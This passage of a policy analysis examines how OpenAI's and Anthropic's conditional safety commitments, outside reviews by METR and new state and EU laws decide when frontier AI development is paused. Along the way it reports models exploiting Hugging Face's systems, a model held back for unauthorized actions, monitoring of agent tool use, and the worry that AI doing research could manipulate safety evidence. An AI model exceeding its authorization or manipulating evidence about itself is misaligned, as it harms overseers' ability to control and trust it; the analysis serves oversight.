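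OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests that its own experts confirmed. It had thus accepted C without definitive evidence but wanted signs of L before acting on it. A conjunctive trigger can hide such a difference because each condition may have its own standard of proof.

The outside evidence is mixed. In *Model Evaluation*, the security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86 percent of the short network security tasks but completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, because it kept losing track between stages. That supports OpenAI, at least for hacking. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work, and argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

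The dispute matters legally because a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, with fines that could reach millions of dollars. When Nolan asked the state attorney general's office about the case, it would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. OpenAI had written, interpreted and applied the condition itself, without a judge, who would have settled a similar argument over a merger contract.

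### "Cannot rule out"

Six months later OpenAI acted on a stricter standard of proof. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before. The Critical threshold is disjunctive. A model meets it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

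For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified them when it wrote this in 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Anthropic had similarly left its higher safety levels unfinished.

OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that didn't yet meet new, stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

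Whether this was less than OpenAI had promised depends on two details of wording. The framework requires a halt when a model *reaches* the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had only failed to rule that out, so on a strict reading it did more than it had to. The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, which a company can do long before building them. Elsewhere, though, the framework requires adequate safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model. OpenAI didn't say in August whether its new security controls met a Critical standard.

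OpenAI's larger slowdown had more than one cause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the evidence about Astra and an earlier incident in which other OpenAI models had exploited the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a looser reason in a post quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. He wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety. That condition sets no threshold and leaves OpenAI to judge whether it has been met.

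It is hard to credit the framework with the two-week pause, because OpenAI had already stopped some research work immediately after the Hugging Face incident. There is better evidence that the written trigger led to a smaller change in monitoring. OpenAI was already monitoring training and evaluation runs in which its strongest models used tools, and after determining that Astra might be Critical, it extended this monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computation required for the monitored work.

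The August statement also describes an internal rule with an unusually complete trigger:

(monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary ∧ staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm) → pause the activity

This rule names who decides (the safety, security and research teams), sets a deadline, and sets a standard of proof under which doubt leads to a pause. Pausing one activity is also far less disruptive than halting a model, so staff have less reason to dismiss an alarm. But outsiders can't see the alarms, and OpenAI's phrase "expected to pause" is weaker than "must pause".

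### The bar for GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. It describes a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

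Jain's explanation suggests that the "bar" was a judgement rather than a threshold. The framework's capability thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but not a model's tendency to exceed its instructions. The framework could still have played a part, because a model that is High in cybersecurity needs protection against misalignment, and one accepted way to provide it is to show that the model consistently follows instructions. Evidence that the model acts without authorization would undermine that case. OpenAI may have reasoned this way, but the published explanation doesn't identify a clause that required it to hold the model back.

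If the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was a judgement, it went against OpenAI's commercial interest, which makes the safety concern more credible. Conditions that a developer judges for itself can evidently lead it to act. But without a stated standard, outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI would hold back a similar model if a rival were about to release one.

### A limit for everybody

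By then Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause, coordinated with OpenAI's rivals, at a staff meeting, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published on September 21, called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries.

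OpenAI did not wait for its rivals, however. On September 26 it paused the training and evaluation of its newest models, along with any use of them that involved tools, according to Luo (2026), in *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a commentary in the *Beijing News*. This was its second halt in three months. The two halts show that OpenAI can stop whatever its rivals are doing, but both were short, so they are little evidence of whether it could sustain a long one.

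OpenAI still applied its April 2025 framework to Astra in August, and its separate compliance document calls the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. But on August 18 OpenAI promised to revise the framework to bring the new safeguards together across training and deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes these safeguards in order, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests before internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

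On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something broader in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise in steps. As *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains, developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further:

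(model reaches the next agreed threshold ∧ developer hasn't shown adequate safeguards) → don't proceed

Unlike the Charter and the competitor clause, this trigger doesn't mention rivals. A developer would have to stop regardless of whether it was ahead or how careful its competitors were. Rivals matter earlier, when each company decides whether to accept the rule. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, and it says its own pause hurt its competitive position. If every company waits for the rest to accept, the rule could fail to take effect, as the test ban treaty has.

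OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Anyone with the right access can calculate it, but the result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces. Companies would have to agree on both and keep the text out of their training data. Like xAI's old honesty score, perplexity is only indirectly related to harm, since a model doesn't become dangerous at any particular value.

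Under OpenAI's proposal, the first check would mainly concern whether people can monitor a model. The company has left open where the first threshold should be and what a developer would have to show to pass.

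## Anthropic's 2026 conditions for delaying development

Unlike the limit that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026, which would stop a developer whatever its rivals were doing, Anthropic's current promises to delay depend on its rivals. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it kept two narrower ones in an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", along with a third promise that doesn't require a delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, leaves the wording of all three unchanged. But the two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic has redefined twice since February.

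### Lead, match, upgrade

A highly capable model is, roughly, one that could replace Anthropic's AI researchers or greatly speed up AI progress. Let H mean that Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and let E(X) mean that Anthropic has clear or strong evidence that X.

The lead clause covers the case in which Anthropic is well ahead:

H ∧ E(no rival will soon have a highly capable model) → delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained

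The matching clause covers the case in which every close rival is careful:

H ∧ E(every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained) → delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good as theirs

The upgrade clause covers single safeguards:

E(some rival has a significantly better safeguard ∧ Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost) → make a significant effort to match it

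Anthropic adds that under the upgrade clause it will "not necessarily delay". This clause requires the least of Anthropic and is the easiest to trigger, because one rival is enough. The clauses that require a delay apply only with evidence about every rival.

The delay could be very long, because the lead clause requires an argument similar to the one Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Under that recommendation, the developer of a highly capable model should be able to argue that using or stealing the model wouldn't make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover malicious employees with the most access, and Anthropic recommends controls that even the chief executive couldn't get around. Karnofsky had thought that comparable protection might require pausing for years.

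### One careless rival

If even one rival close to developing a highly capable model is careless, neither promise to delay applies, however careful the other rivals are and however dangerous Anthropic's own model is. The careless rival can be small or unsuccessful. Any one of 44 states can similarly keep the test ban treaty from taking effect.

Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it can't tell what its rivals are doing. Suppose it has three rivals. Each has a 50 percent chance of soon having a highly capable model, and a rival with such a model has a 70 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. When a rival is far behind or careful, Anthropic has a 60 percent chance of finding good enough evidence of it. Assume all these chances are independent.

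| Situation | If Anthropic knew everything | With the evidence it can find |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close (lead clause) | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| Some rivals are close and all of those are careful (matching clause) | 48.9% | 10.6% |
| Neither promise to delay applies | 38.6% | 86.7% |

Each rival has an 85 percent chance of being either far behind or careful, so the chance that all three are is 0.85³, or 61 percent. Requiring evidence lowers the chance for each rival to 51 percent and the chance for all three to 0.51³, or 13 percent. Even then, Anthropic would have to delay only if its own safeguards fell short.

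Real rivals don't progress independently. They read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they may well approach the threshold together. If all three were certain to be close, the chance that all were careful would be 0.7³, or 34 percent, and the chance that Anthropic had evidence of it would be about 7 percent. A tighter race therefore leaves Anthropic freer to go ahead. By contrast, if each rival had a 40 percent chance of having a better and affordable safeguard, the chance that at least one of the three had one would be 78 percent.

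The matching clause's condition is about "every" rival, so it is technically met when no rival is close. This is harmless because Anthropic would then have nobody to match, and the lead clause covers that case if the evidence is clear.

Anthropic says it drew the clauses narrowly partly because it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgement. Its other reason is the collective action problem it cited when it dropped the pause. It hopes other developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of safety, so that commitments like these can help avoid a race to the bottom. The matching clause gives careful rivals some power over Anthropic, since they can oblige it to keep up by publishing good evidence of their safeguards, but only if every close rival does the same.

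The evidence that rivals publish now is thin. According to the forecaster FutureSearch, Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both of the company's critical levels for AI research as not reached. That helps to show that Google isn't there yet, but the lead clause requires clear evidence that it won't be there soon. FutureSearch estimated about a 31 percent chance that Google would report crossing a critical level before the end of 2027. Whether the evidence is still clear given that estimate depends on what "soon" means, which the policy doesn't define.

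### Getting in and getting out

The lead clause sets a much higher standard of proof for starting a delay than for ending one. The duty to delay begins only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no rival will soon catch up. It ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and Anthropic doesn't have to show anyone why its belief changed.

Suppose "clear evidence" means 95 percent confidence and "believe" means more than 50 percent. A delay would start when Anthropic's confidence in its lead rose above 95 percent and continue until that confidence fell below 50 percent, so Anthropic couldn't resume merely because its evidence had weakened from clear to probable. If the clause instead required clear evidence that the lead was gone, the delay would continue until confidence fell below 5 percent.

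A delay also uses up the lead that justifies it. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, regards three months as a significant lead, and stops work while a rival continues at a steady pace. After three months, the lead has shrunk to three months, and soon afterwards the duty to delay lapses, even if containing the risk would take a year. The lead clause is in effect a promise to use part of a lead for safety, which would matter a lot if Anthropic were two years ahead but very little if it were two months ahead. If the rival catching up is careful, the matching clause may apply instead.

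Press coverage summarized the new policy as a promise to delay if Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is in the lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant:

(leaders think Anthropic leads ∧ leaders think the risk is significant) → delay

The summary makes the promise sound easier to trigger than it is, because the text requires clear evidence about rivals and a highly capable model. It also makes the promise sound weaker, because the text doesn't require anybody to find the risk significant. Anthropic has to delay unless it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, so in Karnofsky's grey zone, where the evidence shows neither danger nor safety, the text would require a delay and the summary wouldn't. The summary also leaves out the matching clause, under which Anthropic may have to delay even if it isn't ahead.

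### What counts as highly capable

Under version 3.4, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is disjunctive, and its second alternative is itself conjunctive:

(models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers) ∨ (progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to ∧ AI plausibly accounts for much of the doubling ∧ the trend seems likely to bring even faster progress)

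The first alternative requires models that could fully substitute for every research scientist and research engineer at the company, at no more than five times the cost. Models that could replace nine tenths of them wouldn't qualify. In practice the second alternative is likely to matter first, and Anthropic has reworded it as follows:

| Version | What has to be true | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
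| 3.0, February | A model could compress two years of progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1, April | Anthropic observes or expects doubled progress, plausibly because of AI, in a trend that "could" bring further acceleration | The pace it would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July | The same, but further acceleration must seem "likely" | That pace, and also the fastest sustained pace before AI helped significantly |

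Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also added the alternative about replacing researchers, which broadened the threshold. Anthropic wrote on its website that the April edits didn't significantly change the policy's substance, but the policy's change log records "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

The April version clarified that a doubling referred to AI progress, not to the productivity of researchers, and the difference is large. In an example in the policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency (how much a developer gets out of the same computing power) each grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9² = 81. If computing power still triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which is three years' worth of gains.

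In the simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), researchers' labor and the computing power for their experiments matter equally, so making labor *k* times as productive speeds up efficiency gains by only √*k*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but writes for herself. Tripling the pace of efficiency gains would take a ninefold increase in labor productivity. Doubling productivity would speed up efficiency gains by a factor of 1.4 and total progress by about 1.2, so the reading that Anthropic rejected would have set a far lower threshold. Still, "two years of AI progress" in the February text more naturally refers to progress than to productivity, so the company's description of this edit as a clarification seems fair.

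The July change is harder to call a clarification. Suppose the easy improvements have run out, and progress would have slowed to half its old pace if AI had not kept it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which met the April test of a doubling, but it is no faster than before, so it fails the July test. Anthropic explains that progress might continue at the same rate in such a case, and that it wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the creation of better AI systems. That is sensible to want to detect, but in the example AI would still be doing much of the research, perhaps including the research Anthropic uses to judge whether its models are safe. Anthropic warns in its recommendations for this threshold that such models might manipulate the evidence.

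Both July edits made the threshold harder to reach. One added a comparison, joined by "and", and the other replaced "could" with "seems likely". The edits narrowed the two promises to delay without changing their wording. Redefining earnings in a loan agreement has much the same effect for a borrower, but requires the lender's agreement.

### 1.97 against 2

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic assessed its models as of July 15, a week after that edit. SiliconANGLE reported that the company found it had not yet reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before.

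METR read Anthropic's private account of how much AI was speeding up its research and found it less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up the research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have told readers more than "less than 2".

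One near miss can't show that anyone deliberately influenced the figure, although it resembles the way borrowers' ratios cluster just inside a covenant. The standard of proof probably mattered more. Anthropic's older policy treated a threshold as crossed unless the company could rule that out, and a company that thinks it plausibly exceeds a factor of 2 hasn't ruled it out. Version 3.4 treats the threshold as crossed only if Anthropic determines that it is.

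The finding is also hard to reconcile with the words "observe or expect". A company that measures 1.97 and thinks the pace is still rising expects to reach 2 soon. Anthropic could answer that it doubted the rise would last, or that another part of the trigger was not met. But the policy doesn't say how soon the expected doubling must come, so a company confident of eventual acceleration could have declared the threshold met long ago, while a cautious one could wait until it had observed the doubling.

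METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but, unlike Anthropic, concludes that they had plausibly crossed the threshold at the time. A finding that they had crossed it would have made the promises to delay relevant and might have obliged Anthropic to commission an outside review.

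In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their only source was the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing.

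METR had much better access for the November work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and read internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It didn't test the unreleased models itself.

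The resulting estimates fall on both sides of the threshold:

| What METR estimated | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Benchmark index since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

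The index combines results from many benchmarks, and its baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it was. The 95 percent interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, and most of the other assumptions fit the data about equally well. The results apply to well-specified tasks, which benchmarks measure best, and it is unclear how far the gains extend to open-ended research.

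The figure of 1.4 might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. The policy's trigger refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whether that means Anthropic's models or all developers' models. On METR's main figures, Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled, but the estimate that included the whole field was well short of doubling.

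The comparison with a world without AI help raises the threshold further. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI (2 ÷ 1.2), and the pace would have to reach 2.4 to be twice as fast. METR's central figures would therefore satisfy one of the two comparisons that Anthropic requires and fail the other. The figures are much too uncertain to settle whether the condition is met, but they show that the July text's requirement to satisfy both comparisons can change the result.

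Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She compared its recent pace with its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and treated AI's share as a separate question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the doubling unsurprising. He pointed out that from public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Only the scores of unreleased models rule that out, so outsiders couldn't have checked this trigger themselves.

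Outsiders still can't check all of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. His reason for secrecy has some force, because publishing methods for faster AI research would spread the danger that the threshold is about. But it also gives Anthropic reason to withhold more of the relevant evidence as it approaches the threshold.

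### Met by expectation

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to declare the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It said it was not relying on observations of current models. The system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.2 did not place that model over the threshold.

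METR's assessment came out between the two filings, but the timing doesn't show that it changed Anthropic's mind. A developer usually has reason to avoid declaring a threshold met. The planned share sale may also have mattered, because it gave Anthropic a reason to warn investors about anything that could disrupt its business.

The filing and the system card don't contradict each other, because the threshold mixes two kinds of fact. Its second alternative concerns the pace of progress, which belongs to a company or an industry, while the policy uses it to define a kind of *model*. Anthropic can therefore expect a doubling without being able to point to any existing model that has crossed. That affects which duties followed:

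| Duty | What else must be true | After November 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment tests | Nothing | Applies, but Anthropic had already planned this work and launched the security projects by April |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | The report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted | Could apply to the next report |
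| Prompt analysis of an internal model | Its risks significantly exceed those already analyzed in public | Depends on the model |
| Delay under the lead clause | Clear evidence that no rival is close | Not due on the declaration alone |
| Delay under the matching clause | Strong evidence that every close rival is careful | Not due on the declaration alone |
| Safeguards recommended for the whole industry | Anthropic never promised them unconditionally | Not due |

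The condition for outside review has an unusually good decision rule. A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions. Any one of the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that finding. The trust must also approve the reviewer, and since April it has been able to demand a review even if the threshold isn't met. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days.

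The other half of the condition is weaker because, if no existing model is highly capable, a report that covers only existing models needs no review, however heavily Anthropic redacts it. The lead clause avoids this problem because it also applies to a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The November declaration therefore did more to meet the first condition for a delay than to meet the condition for a review. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027, and by then Anthropic may have a model that it places over the threshold.

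An outside review also might not show the public much more, because the reviewer must keep trade secrets confidential, although it can criticize the redactions. Anthropic had already given METR the private August report and a great deal of other data when, by its own account, it was still below the threshold. The duty may therefore require little that the company wasn't already willing to do. It would matter most if Anthropic later became less open.

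### Six weeks and fourteen days

In September, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down because their models were doing more and more of the work of creating new ones. On November 30 Anthropic announced it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, by at least six weeks. It would also pause releases and wait 14 days before using new frontier models for capabilities research.

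No written trigger seems to have required these steps. The lead clause would have applied only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival would soon have a highly capable model. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still thought the speed-up might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic has no comparable access to its rivals, so it probably could not have had clear evidence about all of them.

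The matching clause would have applied only if there were strong evidence that every close rival could argue its risks were contained. One careless developer near the frontier would be enough to stop it from applying, and the Future of Life Institute had given xAI a failing grade in July. Anthropic might reply that xAI isn't close to a highly capable model, but it would then need similar evidence for every other developer whose safeguards are in doubt.

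The steps also don't match the form of the clauses. Neither six weeks nor 14 days appears in the policy, and a delay under the lead clause would have no fixed length. It would last until Anthropic could show that the risk was contained or no longer believed it had a significant lead. The closest basis for the steps is the sentence added in April, where Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the clauses don't cover, leaving the decision entirely to the company.

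People who accept Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause can take the slowdown as support, since the company slowed down without a clause forcing it to, as OpenAI did with its Astra models. Williams and Freund had preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. The policy may also have influenced the decision indirectly, because Anthropic had publicly declared that it had reached the threshold it associates with runaway progress, and carrying on as before would have been awkward. Mowshowitz, often a scathing critic of the company, credited it for letting METR investigate, but he wanted fewer redactions and suggested that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

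A critic can draw the opposite lesson from the same events. Anthropic could have kept working at full speed without breaking its written promises, even though it had met the one part of its trigger that concerns its own models. It can also end a voluntary pause at any time, without having to show that the risk is contained or that a rival has caught up. Williams and Freund noted that even the new reports rely largely on what the company says about itself, and Brinsa objects that outsiders see little of the evidence and see it late.

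The threshold may also come too late. Cotra estimates that by the time AI has doubled the pace of progress and kept it there for several months, researchers are working roughly ten times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were already working about twelve times as fast. METR treated those answers as very loose evidence, but if they are even half right, AI had transformed the company's research well before the threshold was met. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. In February it had removed one such threshold, which applied to models that could do an entry-level researcher's job.

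At twice the old pace, six weeks brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did before, so the delay isn't trivial. But it postpones only pretraining, and a company can use the time for other kinds of training or to prepare a better run. The 14-day wait is closer to a proper conditional commitment. Its trigger is the arrival of a new frontier model, its required action lasts a fixed number of days, and neither depends on rivals. An outsider with METR's access could also check it, because METR's data included the date each model became available to most employees.

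## Laws that hold developers to their published frameworks

Since January 1, 2026, a developer that breaks its own safety framework has risked a lawsuit from the state of California, where before it risked mainly bad publicity. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer sets its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors, but the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design the practices and disclose their evidence because they have most of the expertise, and the government checks their claims.

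The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of SB 53 word for word. But it requires somewhat more, since a developer must describe its practices "in detail", and it creates an office that can write further rules. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act instead puts duties directly on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

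| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who must follow a framework | Developers of such models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Signatories of the Code |
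| What they must publish | The framework, reasons for material changes, and a report on each new model | The same | Summaries where needed; the AI Office gets the full documents |
| Who enforces | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new state office | The European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
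| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, but that fine is for breaking the Act, not the Code itself. Neither state law lets members of the public sue over a broken framework, so people whom a dangerous model puts at risk depend on the attorney general to act for them, whereas a lender can act on a breach itself.

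### The same words, with a fine attached

A law that requires a developer to follow its framework enforces the framework as written, including every condition that weakens its commitments. If a commitment applies only when "our leaders judge the risk unacceptable", the state can't enforce it until the leaders make that judgment.

The hypothetical four-condition promise from the first section shows how much such a law can add. The promise had a 27 percent chance of being declared due but about a 21 percent chance of producing the safeguard, because the developer didn't always follow through. Perfect enforcement would raise the 21 percent only to 27 percent, because the conditions would still fail, or go undeclared, just as often.

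During the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 sets a low standard. He said a company can adopt any plan it likes, "changing it as needed", as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. With either model's help, 14 of 100 amateurs in a trial complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Both developers release their models.

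| | Fixed threshold | Leaders' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | No release if more than 10 percent of amateurs succeed | No release unless leaders judge the risk acceptable |
| What the state must prove | The trial result and the release | That the leaders made no such judgement, or didn't believe it |
| Where the evidence is | The trial report | Minutes, messages and testimony |
| Likely result | A violation | No violation, if the leaders were honest |

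The public faces the same danger in both cases, but only the developer that made the clearer promise is likely to pay a fine. A company lawyer who noticed this would recommend the less clear wording.

xAI's history looks a bit like this example. Six months after SB 53 took effect, it replaced its numerical limits with an "overall judgment". The timing fits the worry about vagueness, but xAI also broadened its promise, and it may have had other reasons for the change.

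The fine alone gives a company little reason to be vague. If California had a 90 percent chance of winning a case over the commitment with a fixed threshold and a 10 percent chance over the one that depends on judgement, the vaguer wording would save an average of $800,000 per violation. That is 0.16 percent of the revenue of the smallest developer that has to follow a framework. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, more than a million times the maximum fine. I expect legal costs, embarrassment and demands for internal documents to matter more, and these also fall mostly on companies whose promises are clear enough to break.

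The European Code limits vagueness more directly. It asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. But it allows other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, and "measurable" is open to interpretation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls its tiers for cyberattacks "measurable thresholds", but they contain no numbers. The top tier refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and people could disagree about how many that is.

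### Reasons and false statements

Under the state laws, a vague promise protects a developer less than it appears to, partly because a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives outsiders part of the record that Stelling and colleagues found missing, although no official has to approve the change and the laws don't define what counts as a good enough reason.

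The deadline also apparently lets a developer raise a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. The attorney general could answer that the release violated the published framework, because on Tuesday that was still the old version.

The other rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It has an exception for statements that were made in good faith *and* were reasonable under the circumstances. A statement needs both to qualify, so the rule comes to this:

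(statement is materially false or misleading ∧ (it was made in bad faith ∨ it was unreasonable)) → violation

This indirectly constrains a condition that developers judge for themselves. The state can't replace the leaders' judgement with its own, but if they announce that a risk is acceptable when their own staff have found that it isn't, the announcement may be a violation. Using the earlier figures, a rule that made developers declare every condition that is met would raise the chance that the promise is triggered from 27 to 41 percent, which is more than the duty to follow through can add.

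Proving a violation takes evidence from inside the company. SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney general. It also requires developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Cooley (2026), a law firm, points out that New York's ban on misleading statements covers reports to regulators as well as those to the public. If a company disclosed a risk to regulators but played it down in public, the state could compare the two statements. The word "any" weakens SB 53's duty to send summaries, since a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. But that developer would have to explain why its framework, which must describe how it assesses those risks, didn't require an assessment.

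### Two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a compliance document separate from their voluntary framework. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under SB 53 and uses it as the public summary of its framework under the European Code. Its Preparedness Framework, which contains the thresholds it applied to Astra, remains its "own approach". Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

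OpenAI explains that the voluntary document may define catastrophic risk differently, doesn't depend on the laws' compute thresholds, and can go beyond what they require. Another, simpler reason is probably that a company can be more ambitious in a document it doesn't expect a state to enforce.

| Promise by OpenAI | Voluntary framework | Compliance document |
|---|---|---|
| Release a dangerous model only with adequate safeguards | Yes | Yes, if the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable |
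| Halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards | Yes | No such clause |
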